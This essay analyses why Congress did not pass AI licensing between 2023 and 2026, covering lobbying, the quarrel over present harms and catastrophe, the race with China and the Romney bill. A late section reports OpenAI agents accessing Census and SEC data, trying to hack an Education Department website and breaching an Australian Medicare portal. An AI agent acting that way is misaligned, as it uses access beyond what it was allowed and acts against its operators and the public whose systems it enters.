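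The reversal came too late to explain why Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or 2024. The Senate working group had left licensing out of its roadmap a year earlier, while OpenAI was still on record in favor. But OpenAI's support had already become less useful, because senators could satisfy the company without creating a license. Its representative at the eighth forum had not asked for a law, and in 2024 the company endorsed the bill for a voluntary AI Safety Institute.

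### OpenAI's appeal of September 2026

OpenAI changed course again on 9 September 2026. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had explained the company's strategy for the Trump era to Axios in March 2025, but now he asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. The safety rules would apply to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems and would exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier.

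The same day, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices, urging members to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The company also backed a measure to have outside reviewers assess AI models for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

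Euronews' headline, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), is fair if the appeal is compared with OpenAI's position in May 2025. The appeal is less of a return to the company's position in May 2023, because Lehane did not ask for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. A gate could work much like a license if an official decided which models passed, but it would be closer to the company's own safety policy if the developer decided. Lehane did go beyond ordinary product rules in one respect, by calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

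OpenAI had reasons of both kinds for the appeal. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that the appeal followed several incidents in which AI models, including OpenAI's, had accessed outside systems during testing. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some California bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities" and now supported them, though it had not endorsed them before. That is a sensible reason to change one's mind, but it is awkward for a company that had warned the Senate about more capable models in 2023, because licensing was supposed to be in place before those models arrived.

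### What the lobbying figures count

Many more organizations were lobbying on AI by the time of the roadmap. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the quarterly disclosures lobbyists must file, counted 158 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The count includes any organization whose filings mention AI, so a university seeking research money counts the same as a company opposing licensing.

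OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and it reported about $1.2 million for the first half of 2025. These totals cover all its lobbying, including on energy and chips. The filings list the subjects, the bills and the government bodies contacted, but lobbyists don't have to disclose which side they took. The rise is good evidence that more groups wanted access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show how many of them wanted to stop licensing.

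The opponents are easier to identify from other records. IBM argued against a new agency in sworn testimony. The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed Hawley's Section 230 bill and welcomed the fact that the roadmap did not propose a new agency. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz attacked licensing at the eighth forum, and his firm later hosted Young on stage. Developers of open models had a particular stake in licensing. One of them, Stability AI, sent Blumenthal a letter, which he entered into the Senate Judiciary Committee record in May 2023 along with one from Chamber of Progress.

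These are all examples of access. Showing influence on a particular text would take a company's proposed wording and a draft that changed to match it. Time magazine came much closer to finding such evidence in Europe. In June 2023 it published a paper in which OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Earlier drafts of the AI Act had suggested treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but the version that the European Parliament approved that month did not. Other companies had lobbied for the same change, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

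The evidence is weaker for the Senate roadmap. It left out licensing, which Andreessen Horowitz opposed but Microsoft had endorsed. Young said the forums had led his colleagues toward a light touch, which suggests that some arguments there persuaded them, but he did not credit a particular lobbyist. The clearest case of someone changing a federal AI safety bill is Cruz's amendment to the institute bill, and he was a senator with a vote rather than a lobbyist.

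Campaign money came later still, in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. The fund could make senators hesitate to support a licensing bill in 2026, but it played no part in the failure of licensing in 2023.

### The dispute over funded fellows

Critics also accused the people warning about extinction of buying influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to the leaders of Anthropic.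 The critics said this network was shifting Washington's attention from the harms AI was already causing to remote dangers, and steering it toward licenses that would suit those companies.

Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda of its own and that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a donor dictated legislation, but a foundation that pays for experts can still affect which subjects an understaffed office understands well without instructing anyone. The same concern applied to the industry. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

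If the fellows' backers wanted Congress to concentrate on extinction, they had little success. The licensing framework does not mention extinction. Politico reported that Horizon fellows worked with the Senate Commerce Committee, among others. That committee approved a voluntary institute and reporting duties for companies deploying AI. The fellows could still have had quieter influence, for instance on the choice of witnesses, but it is hard to find a bill that they controlled.

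The reports may have done more damage to the warning's reputation. Opponents could now dismiss a concern about pathogens as the project of a few billionaires. Cruz's charge that AI companies were exaggerating the dangers did not depend on the fellows, but reading about them made the charge easier to believe.

### Present harms against future catastrophe

The disagreement behind this dispute began before Altman testified. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers published a statement responding to the pause letter. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power. They wanted regulation too, mainly to make companies transparent and accountable.

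The disagreement was partly about evidence. When an AI system wrongly denies someone a benefit, there is a victim and a record, but nobody could point to a superhuman machine. It was also about blame, because a warning that AI might take over can make a company's product sound impressive and draw attention away from what its managers are doing now. People worried about catastrophe answered that a government that waits for victims will act too late against some dangers. Both sides could be right, since regulation can fail by overlooking present harms or by acting too late to prevent future ones.

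Marcus did not fit neatly into either camp. In 2023 he asked for a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before wide release. He would have let a company try a product on a million or even ten million people, but not on 100 million without outside review. That is a licensing proposal based mostly on present harms. (Kennedy told him it was a good one, though he was not sure he agreed with it.)

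Companies could also use present harms as an argument against a new regulator. When Coons asked IBM's Christina Montgomery for advice, she said that the country should not "slow down regulation to address real risks right now" and that existing agencies already had authority. Coons objected that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said, "Oh, absolutely." She did not hold very firmly to her case against an agency, but it let IBM side with people who wanted action on bias and misinformation while opposing the strongest proposal at the hearing.

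The quarrel may have reduced support for licensing in Congress, but this is hard to test because neither chamber ever voted on it. The senators who spoke for an agency in May 2023 do not seem to have been put off by the quarrel. Graham, Welch and Booker all argued from familiar harms, and Hirono accepted that much more powerful systems might need a license. Cruz was as hard to persuade about present harms as about extinction. At the 2025 hearing he mocked the idea of "a testing regime to guard against AI" discrimination and called official guidance documents something out of Orwell.

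This also makes it harder to unite the two camps behind one testing bill. Tests for bias would have brought in civil rights groups and helped with Democrats, but they would have given Cruz another reason to object, as they did with the institute bill. A bill limited to pathogens and self-copying models might have drawn more Republicans but given civil rights groups little reason to campaign for it. A licensing law needed support from both parties, so somebody would have had to negotiate a compromise on which tests to include.

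Nobody did so in public. Advocates of the two kinds of rules sent Congress separate lists, and the coalition that protested the roadmap most loudly did not ask for a license. The quarrel probably hurt the licensing proposal more by depriving it of organized supporters and a shared text than by losing it votes. A shared text would have made it harder for Schumer's working group to treat the subject as one on which experts simply disagreed.

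### Was licensing always a bid for protection?

Several senators suspected from the start that companies might benefit from the rules they were requesting. Blumenthal warned in May 2023 that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger", and Marcus described a form of regulatory capture in which the government appears to act while only small companies bear the burden. Altman's answer to a question from Booker about concentration gave them some reason for concern. He said only a few companies would be able to build the leading models, and that having fewer to watch had benefits for safety.

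The theory explains why a large company might welcome regulation: a firm that expects to be regulated has good reason to try to influence the rules as officials write them. This helps to explain why Altman could ask Congress to create an agency while his company worked to soften a European law that would soon pass.

The policies Altman and Smith supported seem to have depended on what they thought Congress might do, and protection from competitors was only one of their aims. This simpler account fits the request of 2023, the retreat of 2025 and the appeal of 2026 better than a constant plan to exclude startups. If a license was mainly a barrier against competitors, 2025 was a strange time to give it up. Both men were telling senators how close the race with China had become, so a barrier at home would have been at least as valuable as before. They may have decided that Cruz would never allow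 one, but that would also mean their position depended on what they expected from Congress.

The theory also fails to explain the other supporters, whose terms a company looking for protection would hardly have chosen. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, which Microsoft and OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to welcome. Bengio and Russell were university professors, and the proof of safety they asked for would have been especially expensive for the leading laboratories. Malo Bourgon's coalition would have banned the systems OpenAI was trying to build.

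## How competition with China absorbed the safety argument

Senators were already treating AI as a race with China when they heard the warnings of 2023. On 19 April, four weeks before Altman testified, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on military uses of AI. Its chairman, the West Virginia Democrat Joe Manchin, said that the subcommittee had supported creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defense act for 2019, and that Congress had put many of the commission's recommendations into later defense acts, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

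Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican and later one of the four senators in Schumer's working group, rejected the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause at the hearing. "The greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead," he said, TechTarget reported. He also asked whether the United States should expect its competitors to pause too, according to Fox News' *AI pause cedes power*. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported. In his opening statement, Sankar had urged spending at least 5 percent of the budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries".

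Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND and had served on the commission, worried about catastrophe as well as China. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an overview of his testimony, he says that new cyberweapons and bioweapons without reliable defenses keep him up at night. He thought the models behind such weapons would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips. On that view, keeping technology from rivals is also a safety measure.

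Matheny proposed several measures that someone concerned only about extinction could have supported. He asked for strong export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for cloud companies to check who their customers were before letting them train large models. He wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, which Biden's order required six months later. He also proposed research on controls built into chips to stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

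### Amodei's breathing room

Dario Amodei similarly combined the two concerns in July. His first recommendation to the Senate Judiciary Committee was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers. His second was mandatory testing, and his third was funding for the science of testing. He argued that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead.

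If supply-chain controls keep Chinese developers a year behind and testing delays each American model by three months, American companies are still nine months ahead. Without such a lead, every month of testing looks like a concession to Beijing. Pairing the controls with standards suited senators who wanted both safety and victory, but Congress could accept the controls and never take up the standards.

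Hawley took up the supply chain at once, but for a different reason. He asked where companies made their chips, whether Congress should ban components from China, and what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said he was more worried about the opposite problem, American technology ending up in the wrong places. Russell said he understood that there were plans to sabotage the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, if China invaded. Hawley called that the best case and said that decoupling from China was vital at every point in the chain. Amodei agreed that moving production to the United States was essential and complained that it would take five to seven years. A chip factory in Arizona would solve Hawley's supply problem, but it would not make any AI model safer.

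The witnesses also gave the senators reasons to worry less about China. Russell, who had been there a month earlier, thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built inferior copies of American systems, and that about 40 of the 50 startups that won awards at an event in Tianjin had state security as their main customer. He considered Britain the closest competitor. His reassurance looked weaker in January 2025, when a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent American technology stocks plummeting.

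Bengio argued that every country needed basic safety rules, because a rogue actor could work somewhere else and viruses do not stop at borders. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures," he said. Blumenthal called the witnesses' observations timely and important, then asked about safety brakes. No senator asked what an agreement with China would contain or how anyone would check that China was keeping it.

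Blumenthal and Hawley put export controls in their licensing framework that September. Licensing depended on an oversight body that did not exist, but the government was already using most of the "export controls, sanctions, and other legal restrictions" that the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) called for in its passage on China.

On 6 December Schumer held the forums on doomsday scenarios and national security a few hours apart. In a brief floor speech that day, he said the morning would cover "long-term risks". He called national security, the afternoon's subject, "one of the most critical and urgent areas of AI" and spoke of the risks of falling behind the Chinese government. The morning's guests were divided over how serious the long-term risks were. Attendees told the Washington Examiner that the afternoon was more straightforward. Its panel, which included the head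 of an aerospace trade group and the former Republican senator Rob Portman, focused on investing enough to keep up with China and giving companies reasons to stay in the United States.

### Why Congress could act on rivalry more easily

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government had already acted against China on chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 subsidized chip factories in the United States, and in October the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anyone who wanted to go further could tighten an existing rule or enlarge an existing budget, whereas supporters of licensing first had to define what to license.

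In December 2024, the Utah Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill covering both chips and AI models. To define the chips, they cited four categories from existing export rules. They had nothing similar to cite for dangerous models, so the bill would have given a new office a year to design an evaluation, decide how much risk existed without AI, and write a standard way of judging the results.

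Some committees and agencies had also been working on competition with China for years. The Armed Services Committees write a defense bill that Congress passes every year, and a Commerce Department bureau enforces export controls. When congressional leaders put together the defense act of 2024, they included a provision on keeping dangerous models from adversaries but left out the bill to establish the AI Safety Institute.

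The United States can restrict chip exports without China's agreement, although the controls work better when allies join in, as the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking equipment in 2023. But a promise not to build certain AI systems is of little use unless China makes it too. Congress cannot negotiate such an agreement itself. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve them.

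Competing with China also brings factories, research grants and military contracts to particular states. Export controls are an exception, since they cost companies such as Nvidia sales in China. Licensing imposes costs on a few companies that can afford lobbyists, and its benefit is that a disaster does not happen.

These advantages had limits. When the working group released its roadmap in May 2024, Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) suggested that presenting it as a way to counter Beijing might help it in a bitterly divided Congress. China was a rare area of common ground, and lawmakers had just required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But Congress provided almost none of the $32 billion a year the roadmap called for. Competition with China made it easier to extend existing programs, but helped much less in securing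 a tenfold increase in spending.

### What if China does not stop?

Rounds's question was a strong objection to the pause. If only American laboratories stopped, the people least willing to cooperate would gain six months on them.

Testing is worth having even if no other country adopts it, because a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen endangers Americans whether or not China tests its own models. Security rules can also help the United States compete by making American models harder to steal, which was one of Matheny's fears. A rule about releasing models does not have to slow research, because a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. A 90-day review would therefore delay sales but leave most of the technical lead intact.

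Loss of control is harder to prevent. If a Chinese laboratory builds a system that escapes, the caution of American companies won't protect anyone. The US government would have to persuade China not to build the system or deny it the means. Bengio wanted an agreement, while Malo Bourgon of MIRI wanted a coalition that would also withhold chips from countries outside it. Matheny's built-in controls might work without China's consent for as long as China needed American chips, but they were still a research project. A senator could have turned a new restriction on chip sales into a bill more easily than any of these proposals.

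### From "extreme risks" to "American dominance"

On 16 April 2024, a month before the roadmap appeared, Romney wrote to Schumer's working group with Senators Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent). They asked that any comprehensive plan for AI include measures against "potential catastrophic risks" from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They cited warnings from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, and also cited a researcher who had got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb. Their framework would have required companies to get a license before releasing the most advanced models.

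The working group did not adopt the framework. In June, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quoted Romney's complaint that no US regulator had yet restricted actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". On 19 December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which was based on the framework.

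The sponsors' presentation of their proposal changed a great deal between April and December. Their April announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed), described the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from future models. The December announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan), still mentioned extreme risks in its headline, but it said the bill's new office would also ensure that the American AI industry "remains dominant over our foreign adversaries".

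Rivalry was already part of the project in April, when the senators wrote that American industry must be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". They copied those words into the bill, which uses the word "dominance" only in its title. The more important differences between the April text and the bill are in what each would do.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
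|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Models | Trained with over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field | Nearly the same |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice, but safety and security standards apply |
| Checks on customers for computing power | All large customers, especially foreign ones | Foreign customers |
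| Before release | Government evaluation and a license | Developer runs the government's test, and an official may prohibit release |
| Overseer | Four options | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day, up to ten years in prison |
| Other countries | A basis for international coordination | Nothing |

Under the bill, the new office would design an evaluation, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", and a developer would run it on its model and submit the results. The office would judge how much the model added to what a person could do without it. It could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days, and prohibit the model's release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer would get an explanation and could improve the model and ask for another review, or appeal to the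 commerce secretary.

Despite its patriotic title, the bill was quite tough on American companies. It supplied much of what the Blumenthal–Hawley outline lacked, including grounds for refusal, a deadline and an appeal. It also gave an official the power to stop a model, which Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill did not. It would have authorized $50 million for the office.

The biggest retreat was dropping the framework's requirement that a developer get a license before releasing its model. The bill let a developer release a model unless the office objected, and the office did not have to open a review. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval". The bill did not clearly require a developer to wait for a review to finish, though the commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation. A prohibition on the 90th day would be useless if the developer had already published the weights.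 The senators also dropped the framework's tiers, under which a riskier model might have gone to vetted customers but not to the public.

That retreat is hard to attribute to competition with China. Moran said the senators had revised their plan after feedback from the technology industry, government and others, and a presumption of approval appeals to companies that want to avoid delays. The sponsors compared their reviews to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers for threats to national security. They had already listed it as a possible model in April.

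Two other changes reflect the rivalry with China more clearly. The framework's checks would have covered an American extremist renting a huge amount of computing power, but the bill required checks only on foreign customers. The senators also dropped their proposal to use the framework as a basis for international coordination. MIRI (2024) had called such coordination essential in its comments on the framework.

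MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) also asked the senators to cover loss of control, because a system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. The senators did not do so, and the bill forbids the office to require tests for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, though the office would study new dangers every two years. The new emphasis on dominance did not create this serious gap, which dated from April.

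Safety groups ignored the bill's title in their statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation headlined its statement *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, although the word "existential" does not appear in the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The sponsors did not explain why they had chosen the title, but Republicans had just won the election, and Romney hoped to start a discussion about what Congress and "the incoming administration" should do. The bill lapsed with that Congress 15 days after it was introduced, so it is unknown whether the talk of dominance would have won it votes.

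### A China hawk who wanted AI rules

Senator Josh Hawley treated China as a rival in AI without losing his concern about catastrophe. On 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success, he introduced a bill to ban trade with China in AI technology, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research with Chinese companies, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Eight months later, he and Blumenthal introduced the Senate bill on mandatory federal testing, which covers loss of control as well as misuse. Hawley distrusted large American technology companies about as much as he distrusted Beijing, and he saw no need to choose between regulating the companies and restricting China.

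Hawley could be tough on both China and American developers, but his two bills together leave little room for the cooperation Bengio had proposed in July 2023. If the ban on joint research is as broad as his office's summary suggests, it would cover research with Chinese companies on how to keep AI under control. The testing bill contains no provision for an agreement with another country.

Similarly, export controls can make catastrophe less likely by limiting how many organizations can train the most powerful models. They can also give the government more time, but whether that helps with safety depends on how the government uses it. By the end of 2024 the United States had chip controls but no law requiring American companies to test their models. Congress had at least some of the time Amodei had wanted for setting standards, but it had not set them.

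### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and they defended the ban largely as a way to beat China. The House passed a broad version. In the Senate, Cruz had to rewrite it, because Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote threshold but allows only provisions with a direct effect on the budget. Under his version, states would get a share of a $500 million AI fund only if they gave up regulating AI for a decade (Texas Tribune, *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025). Cantwell warned that a loophole also put $42 billion in broadband money at risk.

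Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies. "We're in a race with China," said Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected similar statements. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China".

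Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed the provision anyway. These four Republicans and all 47 Democrats would have had enough votes to remove it, 51 in total. Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year compromise that spared some laws on child safety and artists' voices. She agreed, then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*), with Cruz voting in favour.

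The lopsided count exaggerates the opposition. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that just hours earlier the moratorium had looked as though it might survive. Once the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. Still, Cruz's warnings about China were not enough to save the moratorium, even though he controlled the relevant committee and said he had President Trump's support.

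The reasons for the defeat had little to do with catastrophic risk. Blackburn talked about children and entertainers. Cantwell emphasized consumer protection in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and cited opposition from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. One of those attorneys general, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, said he recognized the risk of competition from China but thought the moratorium too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had praised Romney's bill for addressing existential risks, now talked about states' rights, jobs and online safety.

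The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, prepared advertisements reminding conservatives that politicians including Cruz had once been alarmed about superhuman AI "going rogue". There is no sign that this decided any votes. The result shows that an argument about competition with China can lose to a coalition of people who have a current interest to defend and know how to reach their senators, which supporters of licensing had never assembled.

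### Pushed out, or never in place?

It is hard to find any influence that the idea of AI as a shared threat had on domestic regulation, so rivalry with China mostly filled a gap in Congress rather than pushing that idea out. The chip controls predated ChatGPT, and Rounds had rejected a pause before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. When alarm over extinction was greatest, there was no licensing bill and no committee responsible for licensing, while rivalry with China had both laws and committees.

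The appeal to China did not always defeat safety bills. In July 2024 Cruz warned that regulation would put the United States behind in the race, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, but the committee approved the AI Safety Institute bill that same day. After the election, a few Republicans kept the bill out of the year-end legislation, objecting mainly to its connection to Biden.

Rivalry with China affected which safety measures seemed politically acceptable. Chip controls, security against theft and checks on foreign customers all hinder China, so a senator could support them without believing that AI might kill everyone. Requiring developers to give notice before training a model or get a license before releasing it would restrain Americans, so those rules needed a separate justification. By the May 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, even companies that had once asked for licensing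 no longer offered that justification.

The argument that competition with China displaced safety is stronger for international cooperation, because a senator who wants dominance has an obvious reason to avoid an agreement that limits both sides. Romney and his colleagues proposed international coordination in April 2024 and had dropped the proposal by December. But the proposal was only one sentence in a letter, and it did not mention China or suggest what the countries should agree to.

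## What the lack of an incident explains: 2023 compared with 2026

The witnesses of 2023 asked Congress to act on forecasts. Amodei expected AI to make large biological attacks easier within two to three years, and Bengio thought human-level systems might arrive within a few years or decades, but neither could point to a catastrophe or even a near miss. Perhaps no law followed because nothing had gone badly wrong yet, so voters did not demand action and senators could put the matter off. The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of this explanation, because by then AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, staff at the leading laboratories were issuing public warnings, and Congress had bills it could have voted on.

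### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the usual definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in some place or community. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time, so officials and companies cannot prepare their account first.

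The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 fits this pattern well. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade and had years of drafts to work from when it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the wreck. Kingdon thought such events rarely bring an issue to prominence by themselves. They tend to matter when they confirm something people already half believed, or when several come in a row. Only people who already found the forecasts convincing saw ChatGPT's launch as a sign of a possible catastrophe.

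Americans did worry about AI in 2023. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults from the week before Altman's testimony. It found that 61 percent thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22 percent disagreed and the rest were unsure. But people who tell a pollster they fear something may never raise it with a senator. In *Issues and the 2024 Election* (2024), the Pew Research Center surveyed about 8,000 registered voters on how important each of ten issues was to their vote. The economy came first, with 81 percent calling it very important, and AI was not on the list.

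By late 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish AI safety guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Over half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek's summary gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording, and the questions differ from the one Reuters and Ipsos asked, so the two polls don't show a trend. People also readily agree to "guardrails," as Schumer's forum guests had shown.

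None of these 2026 figures measures how much AI mattered to people's votes. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterms. He is not a neutral source, since he wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but candidates in 2024 had much less reason to discuss the subject.

### Break-ins and a resignation

The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company's agents had obtained data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*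 (2026).

Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These cases only partly fit Birkland's definition, because nobody died, the direct harm was small, and in the Australian case the news came out about three months late. They fit Kingdon's idea of a series much better. Each made it a little harder to claim, as Nvidia's William Dally had to senators in 2023, that an AI system acting against its operators' wishes was science fiction.

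Warnings from inside the companies came at the same time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Bloomberg's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from the industry. Researchers had left AI laboratories with similar warnings before. This time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast" (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*).

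Coxon's warning was still a forecast, and his resignation does not show that it was right. In 2024, Cruz had dismissed the companies' warnings as a bid for favorable rules. That charge is harder to make against Coxon, because a researcher who quits has nothing to gain from a license that protects his former employer.

The break-ins and the warnings reached Congress together, so it is difficult to say which had more effect. Solender traces several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees spoke out. Hawley and Blumenthal emphasized the break-ins. In their letter demanding a vote on S. 2938, their testing bill, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Their evidence was about hacking, and although it made loss of control easier to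 take seriously, a senator could accept all of it and still think extinction far-fetched.

### The bills of September

In 2023 the main licensing proposal was a one-page outline. By September 2026, members of Congress were promoting several bills with different approaches to catastrophic risk, and three senators were negotiating another.

Those three were John Thune, now the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar. Companies building the most capable models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes another idea in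 the talks, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

Cruz's part in this is one of the clearest signs of change. In July 2024 he had called the existential dangers "all theoretical". Now he wrote that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats. He had helped keep the AI Safety Institute out of law, but he was now discussing a power to stop models, which the institute never had. He was still not enthusiastic about regulation, and he had canceled a committee markup on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

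*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Five days later the text was still unpublished. Thune told reporters he thought the bill was the "right approach" but was not sure it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Aides said it built on the accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024.

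In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Frontier Act. It would require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they handled their most advanced models, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Trahan said the bill should "just be the start", and she wanted responsibility for safety to be in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a tougher but narrower bill that would require powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

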